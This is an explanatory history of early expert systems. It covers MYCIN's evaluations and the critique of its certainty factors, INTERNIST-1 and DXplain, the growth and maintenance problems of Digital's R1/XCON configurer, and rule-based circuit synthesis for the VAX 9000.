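The team evaluated MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two studies, both on bacteremia. In the first, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. The second also used 15 cases, with five reviewers from Stanford and five from elsewhere. MYCIN's approval rating was about 75% in both.

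Without ratings of human prescribers for comparison, nobody could tell whether 75% was disappointing or close to the best anyone could achieve. The reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they applied stricter standards than they would to a colleague. They also disagreed with one another about the best treatment.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) addressed these problems in a study of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case, and at most three could be viral. The researchers prepared a detailed summary of each patient's pre-treatment condition and ran MYCIN using only the information in that summary.

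Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each wrote a prescription for every case, working from the same summaries. They could consult textbooks and had no time limit. Including MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

The researchers put the prescriptions into a standard format and a random order, then sent them to eight specialists outside Stanford who had published on the treatment of meningitis. These evaluators did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They first recommended a treatment themselves, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

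| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
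| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, and never missed a treatable organism. The county hospital's physicians never missed one either, but they tended to prescribe more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

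MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone in the three cases where its choice did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so a prescriber could get a poor rating on a question that divided the experts evenly.

Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the main limitation of their study. They used only ten because each evaluator had to analyse complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that it performed at the level of specialists but not that it was better than them. The study also tested only the choice of drugs, and every patient had infectious meningitis, the condition for which the team had written the rules.

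### What a reader of the rules could foresee

Seven prescriptions in the study failed to cover a treatable organism, and five of these were for the same case of tuberculous meningitis. One clue to the diagnosis was that the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. Physicians sometimes say that you have to think of a disease to recognise it, but Yu and colleagues pointed out that MYCIN does not have this problem, because "rare diseases are never 'forgotten'" once somebody has entered them. It would check the risk factors for tuberculosis the same way in every patient.

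The organisms MYCIN could consider were predictable from the way it worked, but they depended on what people had entered. Its list held 120 organisms, and it could not consider one that was missing. Rules linked only 25 of the 120 directly to evidence, and MYCIN reached the others through tables or the results of earlier cultures.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They took the ten meningitis cases and rounded every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. The original scale divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 intervals. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

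| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

No treatment changed until the scale was reduced to four intervals. Even with two, when every positive certainty factor had to be 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, so errors had little chance to multiply. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there were no certainty factors to combine. And one drug works against many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same when the list of suspected organisms changed.

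Predicting which treatment MYCIN would recommend therefore doesn't require knowing whether an expert gave a rule a certainty factor of 0.7 or 0.8, but predicting which organisms it would list requires more precision. The team warned against relying on the order of organisms with similar scores, and thought certainty factors might be unsuitable in a field that demanded a single best diagnosis.

### The assumptions behind certainty factors

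Shortliffe and Buchanan tried to base certainty factors on probability theory. They defined a positive factor as the share of remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative factor as the share of existing belief that the evidence removes. In 1986, David Heckerman, a researcher at Stanford's medical school, showed that this definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined factors.

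*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), a later republication of that analysis, gives the example of a hypothesis with an initial probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence, one with a factor of 0.7 and the other with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, it removes 70% of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82. The unfavourable evidence then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. Under the original definition, the same two findings could therefore lead a physician to think the hypothesis either fairly unlikely or quite likely, depending on their order. MYCIN's formula for mixed signs gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order, so the program was consistent, but its factors could not fit the definition its designers had given them.

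Heckerman found an interpretation that does fit. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Calling this ratio L, a positive certainty factor is

CF = 1 − 1/L.

A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Under probability theory, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, which gives 2.5 × 2 = 5. A ratio of 5 corresponds to a factor of 0.8, the same result as MYCIN's formula.

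The multiplication is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true or false, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates the problem with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died seem to be strong evidence together, but if all three come from the same telephone interview, they provide little more evidence than one would. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, MYCIN's formula gives 0.94 whether or not the reports share a source.

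The assumption is especially hard to meet when there are more than two competing hypotheses, as in MYCIN. "Not *Streptococcus*" covers all the other organisms on the list. A finding that points to one of them also changes which other findings to expect, so findings are generally not independent when *Streptococcus* is absent.

A rule also takes no account of why its condition is true. Suppose a neighbour reports that a burglar alarm is ringing, and the owner knows that earthquakes can set it off. News of an earthquake makes it more certain that the alarm rang, but less likely that there was a burglary. Under the rule "if the alarm rings, there has been a burglary", the news would increase the belief in a burglary. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't solve the problem, because if nobody has reported an alarm, news of an earthquake should not affect the belief in a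 burglary.

MYCIN's builders included overlapping evidence so that the program could still reach a conclusion if one result was missing. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. To limit double counting, the team put related findings into a single rule where possible and adjusted the certainty factors of overlapping rules by hand. As a result, anyone adding a rule had to know about the existing ones, which undermined the idea that each rule could stand on its own.

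The team's main defence was that MYCIN gave good advice anyway. They also came to see certainty factors as measuring both how likely a conclusion is and how important it is to act on it. A rule for burn patients emphasised *Pseudomonas* partly because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Combining the two is sensible for choosing drugs, but it makes a factor of 0.8 harder to interpret or check. The rounding experiment doesn't answer Heckerman's objection either, because rounding the factors leaves any double counting in place.

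Heckerman favoured belief networks, graphs that show which facts directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. Shortliffe came to see their advantages too. Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### Amniotic fluid from a male patient

John McCarthy, the creator of LISP, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, had come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted the answer. Its builders had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, mainly to keep it from asking foolish questions, but evidently nothing in its knowledge base used that fact to reject the sample.

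*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that people without medical training found similar errors through sheer ignorance. MYCIN checked that each answer was among those it expected, but this missed some medically impossible combinations of answers. It relied on the user to know that the patient was a suitable case and to describe the case sensibly. The meningitis study could not have revealed this brittleness, because physicians had chosen the patients and written the summaries.

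### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

The team intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they largely stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. MYCIN ran only on expensive computers that hospitals did not have. A consultation usually involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which asked for laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. Physicians could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. Most found it easier to telephone a specialist.

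MYCIN also covered too few conditions to justify the effort, and the physicians at Stanford's teaching hospital were not those who most needed its help. Funding agencies wanted either a finished medical product or pure AI research, and after the first three years only the AI research received support. The builders later said they had been naive to assume that a clear need and good performance would be enough for physicians to adopt the program.

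Physicians needed a computer consultant to explain its advice, but explanations were not enough to make them use one. In a survey, 200 physicians ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program, since they remain responsible for treatment. MYCIN could explain its advice better than most programs of its time, but physicians still had little reason to use it.

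MYCIN's inference engine was used for longer than its medical rules. The team removed the knowledge of infections and called the remaining program EMYCIN. Builders then added knowledge bases for other problems to create new systems, including PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests.

### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh to diagnose diseases throughout internal medicine, a much wider field than MYCIN's. For each of more than 500 diseases, the program listed the findings that occur with it and gave each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. The program added points for findings that a disease would explain and subtracted them for expected findings that were absent and important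 findings that the disease left unexplained. Heckerman noted that this scoring system resembles adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios.

*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the hospital physicians who treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35.

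INTERNIST-1's developers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms developed, it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its reasoning. It covered a wider field of medicine than MYCIN, which made it harder for a physician to predict which cases it would get wrong, since an error in one disease's profile could affect its comparison with many others.

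### DXplain and language models

DXplain, a program of the same general type, has stayed in use. Massachusetts General Hospital began developing it in 1984. A physician enters a patient's findings, and the program compares them with thousands of disease profiles and returns a list of possible diagnoses. The physician makes the final judgement, so the list can be useful even when its first suggestion is wrong.

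*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman et al., 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) compared DXplain with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, on 36 cases from three academic medical centres. The cases were unpublished, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers ran each case with and without laboratory results and checked whether the correct diagnosis was among each system's suggestions.

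| System | Correct diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 58% |

DXplain did best under both conditions, but the differences were not statistically significant. With laboratory results, its lead over GPT-4 was three cases out of 36. Feldman and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, because language models can read a physician's notes directly, while DXplain needs its input as separate findings.

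OpenAI and Google had already released stronger models by the time the study appeared, so it provides little evidence of how DXplain compares with current ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 304 cases from the same journal series that had supplied INTERNIST-1's test. The models had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A Microsoft system built around OpenAI's o3 was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy. Practising physicians averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The paper did not test DXplain or any other expert system.

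## R1 and the configuration of computers

R1 worked out how to assemble VAX-11/780 computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started building it in December 1978, and Digital, which called it XCON, began using it in manufacturing in January 1980. Unlike MYCIN, R1 became part of an organisation's daily work, and its developers had to update it for new products for years. Its history is therefore evidence of how well people can predict the effects of changing a set of rules, as well as the effects of running it.

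On most orders, R1 reached a solution without backtracking, in about a thousand small steps, and engineers could trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. They were much less able to predict which orders would expose a gap in the rules, and by 1987 Digital found the program increasingly hard to change.

### Checking and completing an order

Digital let customers choose from many options instead of selling a few standard systems, so most of its computers were one of a kind. Technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling it. Polit, a Digital employee, describes this work in *R1 And Beyond* as a bottleneck that the company had repeatedly failed to automate.

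In *R1*, McDermott (1980) divides the job into two parts. The first is to check that the order is complete and add whatever is missing. The second is to decide where everything goes and how to connect it. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. R1 had a database of the 420 components available for the VAX, with about eight properties for each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support.

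Many of the constraints are easy to overlook. For example, circuit boards plug into frames called backplanes, which have either four or nine slots. A box holds five 4-slot backplanes, and a 9-slot backplane can usually replace two of them. But it can't replace the second and third, because they draw power from different regulators, and all the boards in one backplane must use the same regulator.

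### Match, choose, act

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a production-rule language from Carnegie Mellon. R1 used forward chaining, and its engine repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. **Match.** Find every rule whose conditions fit the current contents of working memory, which holds the components, the layout so far and the name of the current subtask.
2. **Choose.** Pick one of these rules.
3. **Act.** Carry it out, which usually changes working memory.

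R1's rules belonged to subtasks, which McDermott called contexts, and could normally fire only during their own subtask. There were six main groups:

| Main task | Rules |
|---|---|
| Check the order for serious problems and correct them | 196 |
| Fill the cabinets for the central processor | 87 |
| Fill the cabinets and boxes for the unibus, which connects devices such as printers | 256 |
| Assign connection panels | 30 |
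| Lay out the system on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

Another 106 rules produced the output, for a total of 772.

Several rules often match at once, and choosing among them is called conflict resolution. Often the choice made no difference, for example when R1 could use any one of several identical disk drives. When it did matter, R1 chose mainly by specificity. A rule that had all the conditions of another, plus some more, went first. McDermott could therefore write a general rule for ordinary cases and separate rules for exceptions, which overrode it much as a fact about penguins overrides a fact about birds in a semantic network.

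Each context also had an exit rule whose only condition was that the context be active. The other rules in the context took priority because they were more specific, so R1 left a subtask only when it had nothing more to do there. The University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* lists other ways to resolve conflicts, such as preferring rules that match recently added facts and not repeating a rule.

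### Installing a power supply

McDermott prints four of the nine rules for assigning power supplies. In shortened form, they are:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A module in a cabinet has space for a power supply, and none is available | Add a power supply to the order |
| 2 | A module in a cabinet has space for a power supply, and one is available | Install the power supply |
| 6 | The module is a unibus adaptor, a power supply is available, and no H7101 regulator is available | Add an H7101 regulator to the order |
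| 7 | The module is a unibus adaptor, and both a power supply and an H7101 regulator are available | Install both |

Suppose R1 has just put a unibus adaptor in a cabinet, and the customer has ordered neither a power supply nor a regulator. Leaving aside the exit rule, which always matches, R1 proceeds as follows:

1. Only rule 1 matches, so R1 adds a power supply of the right voltage and frequency.
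2. Rules 2 and 6 now match. Rule 6 is more specific, so R1 adds a regulator.
3. Rule 6 no longer matches because there is a regulator, but rules 2 and 7 do. Rule 7 is more specific, so R1 installs the power supply and the regulator together.
4. No module needs a power supply any more. The exit rule fires, and R1 moves on.

A reader who saw only rule 2 would predict that R1 installs the power supply at step 2, without a regulator. Rule 2 is correct for most modules, but to predict what R1 will do, the reader also needs to know the exceptions and how the engine ranks them.

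McDermott also prints R1's output for a real order of 142 components. R1 added parts, including one H7101 regulator. The order included ten disk drives but only one controller, which could support eight. R1 left two drives out of the layout and printed a note that the customer might have forgotten a second controller.

### Why R1 rarely had to backtrack

McDermott had expected R1 to propose steps, test them and withdraw the bad ones. As the program developed, he found that it almost never needed to, because it usually had enough information at each step to choose an acceptable action. It also made decisions in an order that kept later ones from upsetting earlier ones. For example, R1 assigned boxes to cabinets before it filled the boxes, because filling them required information about how far along the unibus each circuit board would be. The triangular tables that guaranteed success for GPS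 depended on a similar ordering.

People doing the same job did backtrack, especially novices, who often made decisions in the wrong order.

The exception was placing modules on the unibus. There is a best sequence for the modules, based on their priority and speed, but it may not fit in the available boxes. Finding a good sequence that does fit is a packing problem with no known general solution that avoids search. R1 tried the best sequence first if there seemed to be enough space. If that failed, it allowed small departures from the sequence, then larger ones, and finally added another box to the order.

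R1 fitted the modules on its first attempt in 18 of 20 sample orders. The other two orders took three attempts each, and each failed attempt used an average of 281 steps. These two orders had 99 components each and took almost 1,900 steps each, while an order with 102 components and no failed attempts took 1,083. The size of an order was therefore quite a good guide to R1's running time, unless the modules were hard to fit.

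### How accurate was R1?

The answer depended heavily on who was counting and what they counted.

| Period | Who judged | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1979 | Six configuration experts | Mistakes in 50 orders | 12 mistakes |
| Early 1980 | Experts | Acceptable configurations, out of more than 300 | All but nine |
| May–December 1980 | Factory staff who supervised R1 | Orders that led to a problem report | About 40% |

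*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the first test. The experts took eight hours to check the first order, two for the second and about one for each of the rest. They received the orders in groups of ten. After each group, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the errors, and R1 ran the faulty orders again with the next group, so the program was improving during the test. If each of the 12 mistakes occurred in only one order, at least 38 of the 50 orders were correct on the first attempt. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those human configurers normally worked out.

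The nine unacceptable configurations out of more than 300 imply a success rate of at least 97%. The 40% rate of problem reports a few months later seems to contradict this, but not every report meant that R1 had made a mistake. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups:

- an incorrect component description in the database
- an incorrect rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as someone had entered it
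- a misunderstanding by the person reporting the problem

Only the first three were faults in R1 or its database. If the groups were equal in size, such faults affected about 24% of orders. That was still far worse than the early results. Many people at Digital were disappointed, because they had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly by then.

McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders. His statistics on the 20 sample orders support this. Leaving aside the rules for output, R1 used about a third of its rules on all 20 and another third on none. Many rules dealt with rare situations, so even a run of several hundred successes could leave many of them untested. Orders had also become more complex by June 1980, and a rewritten version of the program, which may have introduced new errors, came into use at around the same time.

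Later figures are more favourable but harder to interpret. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, but does not explain what counted as accurate. It also reports savings of $25 million a year without saying who estimated them. According to a University of Auckland teaching text, Digital put the savings from avoided configuration errors at about $40 million a year. Digital had an interest in presenting the project as a success, and neither text shows how the savings were calculated. But the company kept paying to maintain the program for years, which suggests that it thought the benefits were substantial.

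### From 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after rewriting | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The first version could configure simple orders, but handling special situations required adding twice as many rules as it started with. Experts could describe the main subtasks clearly but struggled to list exceptions when asked. They would assure McDermott that they had told him everything, then look at R1's output and ask how it could have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once an expert had seen the mistake.

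At this stage, mistakes were easy to correct. It was usually clear which subtask a mistake had occurred in, so McDermott could find the faulty rule, ask the expert what should have happened, and split the rule into two that distinguished the cases. In 1980 he wrote that harmful side effects from these corrections were rare and usually stayed within one context.

In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of the language, and reduced it from about 750 rules to 500 while adding some capabilities. They removed about 100 unnecessary rules that tested whether a subtask was complete, and another 50 that the new language made unnecessary. They added about 50 rules to provide new features or replace ordinary program code. They eliminated about 150 more by removing duplication, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. McDermott was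 surprised by how much smaller the program became. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a "convoluted" knowledge base, and expected that R1 would need rewriting again.

R1 then grew because its users wanted it to do more. It always added any component missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. But this made its output unusable in the factory for about a fifth of orders. Factory staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they needed a layout without the missing parts. McDermott and two people at Digital added about 50 rules that let R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing one. Another 100 rules handled special requirements from individual customers, and 100 more planned the layout of the room. The first two additions required almost no changes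 to existing rules, which is good evidence that people could still extend R1 safely at this size.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, describe R1's performance as satisfactory but say the program was becoming increasingly difficult to change. They report that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week.

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Digital took over R1, most of the maintainers were engineers with no AI experience, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, partly to supply maintainers for R1 and its other expert systems.

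### How a readable rule can have unexpected effects

Competition between rules is one cause of unexpected behaviour. For example, Digital might introduce a new unibus adaptor whose power supply goes in a different position, and an engineer might add a special case of rule 7 for it. Later, a colleague might add another special case for computers with a backup battery, which need a different regulator. Both new rules would work when tested separately.

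Then a customer orders the new adaptor together with a backup battery. Both rules match, and neither is a special case of the other, so the preference for specific rules does not determine which fires first. This is the same kind of conflict as in the Nixon diamond. The first rule would install the power supply in the right position with the wrong regulator, and the second would install it with the right regulator in the wrong position. Whichever fires first uses up the power supply, so the other cannot fire. To foresee this, the second engineer would have had to know about the first engineer's rule and consider an order that needed both.

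R1's 666 configuration rules form about 221,000 pairs, far too many for anyone to check. But the rules were divided among 84 contexts, with an average of about eight in each, which limited how many pairs could compete. If every context had exactly eight rules, only 28 pairs could compete within each one, or 2,352 in total.

The other cause is that a rule can change something in working memory that affects a later subtask, and contexts do not prevent this. McDermott's description of the unibus contains an example. One rule puts a ten-foot cable between two boxes and adds ten feet to the recorded length of the unibus. If the length exceeds a limit, R1 must install a repeater, a device that boosts the signal. The repeater needs its own backplane, which leaves less space for other modules. R1 may then have to add another box to the order, and possibly another cabinet to hold it. So an engineer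 who edits a rule about cables may change how many cabinets a customer needs.

McDermott tried to measure how closely the rules were connected by counting how many different rules could fire immediately after each one. In the 20 sample orders, the average was about two, and the contexts implied that it could not exceed eight. McDermott's shorter 1980 paper on R1 gives an estimate of three. He considered an exact figure "more or less impossible" to obtain, because it would require tracing the effects of every possible order.

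Given the same order, rules and database, R1 would still produce the same result every time, and a record of the rules that fired would show how R1 had reached it. Engineers could therefore explain an error much more easily than predict it.

### The RIME redesign

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and writing a successor to R1 in it. In the old program, readers often had to work out whether a rule was there to suggest an action, reject one, choose between several or carry one out. RIME required developers to organise rules by these roles, so the order of steps depended less on how the engine ranked competing rules.

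Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version could be to maintain than the old one. Digital was still writing the new version in 1987, so they did not have years of maintenance records to compare. Judith Bachant, one of the three researchers, had also helped to develop RIME. Their study is therefore better evidence of what was wrong with the old program than of how well RIME fixed it.

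In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) similarly argue that large rule bases are hard to change because the function of each rule is usually unclear, and that hidden conflict-resolution strategies make rules less predictable. They call the maintenance of R1 a "nightmare". In their own system, CLASP, a rule names an operation, and separate methods specify how to perform it in different situations. The designer states how the program should choose among these methods.

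CLASP also uses definitions of the kind introduced by KL-ONE to work out which method is more specific. Suppose one method applies to a person with a child who is a college graduate, and another to a "successful father" with a daughter. If a successful father is defined as a father whose children are all college graduates, the second method is a special case of the first, even though it does not mention graduates. Yen and colleagues illustrated this with small examples, so their work does not show how the approach would perform with thousands of rules.

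### Was the problem size or changing products?

R1's history may show that rule systems become unpredictable as they grow, or that Digital's products changed so fast that any program for configuring them would have been expensive to maintain. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. This is close to the share of rules that Soloway and colleagues say changed, so new products could account for most of the editing. Digital's failed attempts to write a conventional program also suggest that the task itself was difficult.

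However, a high rate of change does not by itself explain why changes were becoming harder to make. A growing range of products would explain some of the difficulty, because each new component has to work with more existing ones, which would be a problem in any software. Digital had no successful conventional program for the same job, so nobody can compare R1 with one directly.

The 1980 rewrite is the best evidence that the way the rules had accumulated also mattered. R1 supported about 420 components before and after the rewrite, but the new version did slightly more with a third fewer rules. At least 150 of the old rules existed because people had added knowledge one correction at a time, not because the products required them. Changes to the products probably determined how many edits Digital had to make, while interactions among the rules made each edit riskier than necessary.

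## Rule-based systems that designed circuits

Digital, which relied on R1 to configure its computers, also used production rules to design its first mainframe, the VAX 9000. Its program SID (Synthesis of Integral Design) produced most of the machine's gates. Thaddeus Kowalski and Donald Thomas had already worked on the VLSI Design Automation Assistant (DAA), a program for an earlier stage of circuit design. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, is the technique of putting many thousands of transistors on one chip.

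Unlike R1's maintainers, people who write rules for circuits can check whether two small circuits always give the same output, so they can know in advance that a well-tested rule will preserve what a circuit does. Predicting the finished chip's speed and power use is much harder.

### From an algorithm to a list of parts

Kowalski (1984) described DAA in a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *The VLSI Design Automation Assistant*. A designer gives the program an algorithm that describes what the chip should do. According to Kowalski (1987), DAA turns this into a list of operating units, registers, data paths and control signals. Registers hold values, data paths carry them between parts, and control signals determine what each part does at each step. The list does not depend on a particular technology, so it may call for an adder without specifying which gates to build it from.

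Suppose the algorithm contains the instructions X = A + B and Y = C + D. One design has two adders and does both sums at once. Another uses a single adder for one sum after the other, which takes two steps and needs extra switches to select the inputs. Both designs are correct, and which is better depends on how fast the chip must be, how much space it has, and whether other parts of the algorithm could use the second adder. Ten additions can be divided among adders in 115,975 ways, from one shared adder to ten separate ones, not counting the choices of registers and connections.

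*An Artificial Intelligence Approach to VLSI Design* (1985), from Bell Labs, argues that VLSI design involves too many facts and unstated constraints for a recipe to work, and that an expert system offers a way to organise the knowledge. Kowalski, Geiger and colleagues (1985) describe a series of programs that turns an algorithm into a chip layout. Some of the programs are expert systems and others use conventional algorithms, and the human designer stays in control.

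Kowalski's 1987 chapter presents a design for IBM's System/370, a family of mainframes, as evidence that DAA's design knowledge was general. A commercial processor is a much harder test than a textbook circuit, but one processor chosen by the program's author is weak evidence of how DAA would handle an unusual design. Completing a design also doesn't show that the design is good, as the example of the two additions illustrates.

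### What people did and what SID did

SID began at a later stage of the design, after people had chosen the main parts. Hooper and Eck describe it in *Synthesis in the CAD System Used to Design the VAX 9000 System*, an article in Digital Technical Journal's *VAX 9000 Series* (1990). The article cites a paper by Kowalski and Thomas (1985) on DAA's knowledge base. Donald Hooper led SID's development, so the figures for its performance come from its builders.

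The VAX 9000 had about 700,000 gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR, and Digital considered it six times as complex as its predecessor. On earlier projects, logic designers drew the circuits gate by gate and could not start until other engineers had defined the cells, the ready-made groups of gates available on a chip. With SID, the logic designers drew larger parts, such as adders and multiplexers (switches that select one of several inputs), while other engineers defined the cells and specialists wrote rules for turning the drawings into cells.

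Each rule recorded something a logic designer had done once, so that SID could repeat it in similar circumstances. Hooper's group created Ruleform, a rule language that reads somewhat like English. Rule writers could use short names for parts of the circuit, such as "sources" for the components that feed the current one, and SID compiled each name into LISP code that found those parts. The rules made up most of SID's compiled code and took up more than 10 megabytes of memory. Hooper and Eck had estimated that expert performance might require thousands of rules, but they do not report how many the group finally wrote.

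SID applied its rules in groups, starting with those that expanded large parts into simple gates. These are the approximate totals for the 77 chip designs it worked on:

| Purpose of the rules | Times SID applied them |
|---|---|
| Expand large parts into individual bits | 28,567 |
| Simplify the logic | 11,550 |
| Choose cells | 58,597 |
| Correct violations of electrical and design rules | 7,392 |
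| Improve timing by adjusting connections and logic | 85,008 |
| Increase power on slow paths | 27,874 |
| Set parameters for other design programs | 165,000 |

### Why a replacement could be safe

One of the rules that Hooper and Eck print replaces four gates with one cell. It looks for an OR gate with three inputs, each of which comes from an AND gate with two inputs. Together the four gates compute

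(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F).

In outline, SID applies the rule as follows:

1. It checks that the gates have this arrangement.
2. It finds which of the six signals is on the slowest path. To do this, it uses a "timing debt", the number of picoseconds (trillionths of a second) by which a path exceeds its time limit.
3. It replaces the OR gate with a cell that does the work of all four gates, and connects the slowest signal to a fast input.
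4. It removes each AND gate whose output no longer goes anywhere.

Six signals that are each on or off have 2^6 = 64 combinations, so a computer can try them all. If the new cell gives the same output as the four gates for every combination, the rest of the circuit receives the same values as before. The replacement is therefore safe wherever the pattern occurs, including in chips designed after the rule was written. Connecting the slowest signal to a fast input is also safe, because the output doesn't depend on the order of the pairs or the order within a pair.

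If each replacement preserves the circuit's function, so does any series of replacements, in whatever order SID applies them. *Rule Structure in a Procedure for Synthesis of Logic Circuits* (Hooper and Kundu, 1988), a patent application from Digital, describes rules that replace components while keeping the circuit logically equivalent. Someone who trusts the rules can therefore predict what the finished chip will compute from the original drawing alone, without following the thousands of steps in between. Predicting the Logic Theorist's behaviour in detail, by contrast, required simulating the program.

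This guarantee resembles soundness in logic, which does not protect against false premises. If a designer's drawing contains a mistake, SID will likewise reproduce it in gates. The guarantee also does not cover the clock and test circuits that SID added.

Hooper's group tested each rule separately by simulating it with full sets of input patterns. Hooper and Eck do not explain how this worked for the rules that generated large parts. A 32-bit adder, for example, has at least 64 inputs and therefore more than 18 billion billion input combinations. The group also could not test every interaction between rules.

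Simulation of the finished gates revealed 13 bugs caused by SID. Hooper and Eck attribute them to typing errors in the rules and incorrect interactions between rules, but don't say how many were of each kind. If every rule had preserved the circuit's function in all circumstances, no combination of rules could have changed it, so some rules probably relied on assumptions about the surrounding circuit that other rules made false.

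### Choosing between competing rules

Several rules could match the same component. The rule that replaced four gates had priority over rules that replaced fewer. A related patent by Hooper and Kundu, *Procedure and Data Structure for Synthesis and Transformation of Logic Circuit Designs*, describes a priority field in each rule that settles such conflicts. Their system keeps applying rules until none matches.

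According to Hooper and Eck, the order of SID's rule groups and the priorities within them decided some conflicts between rules in advance. Speed targets often took effect through the rules' own conditions, which could test a path's timing debt before the rule changed the path. Popular accounts say that targets for speed and area settled the conflicts, which is partly right.

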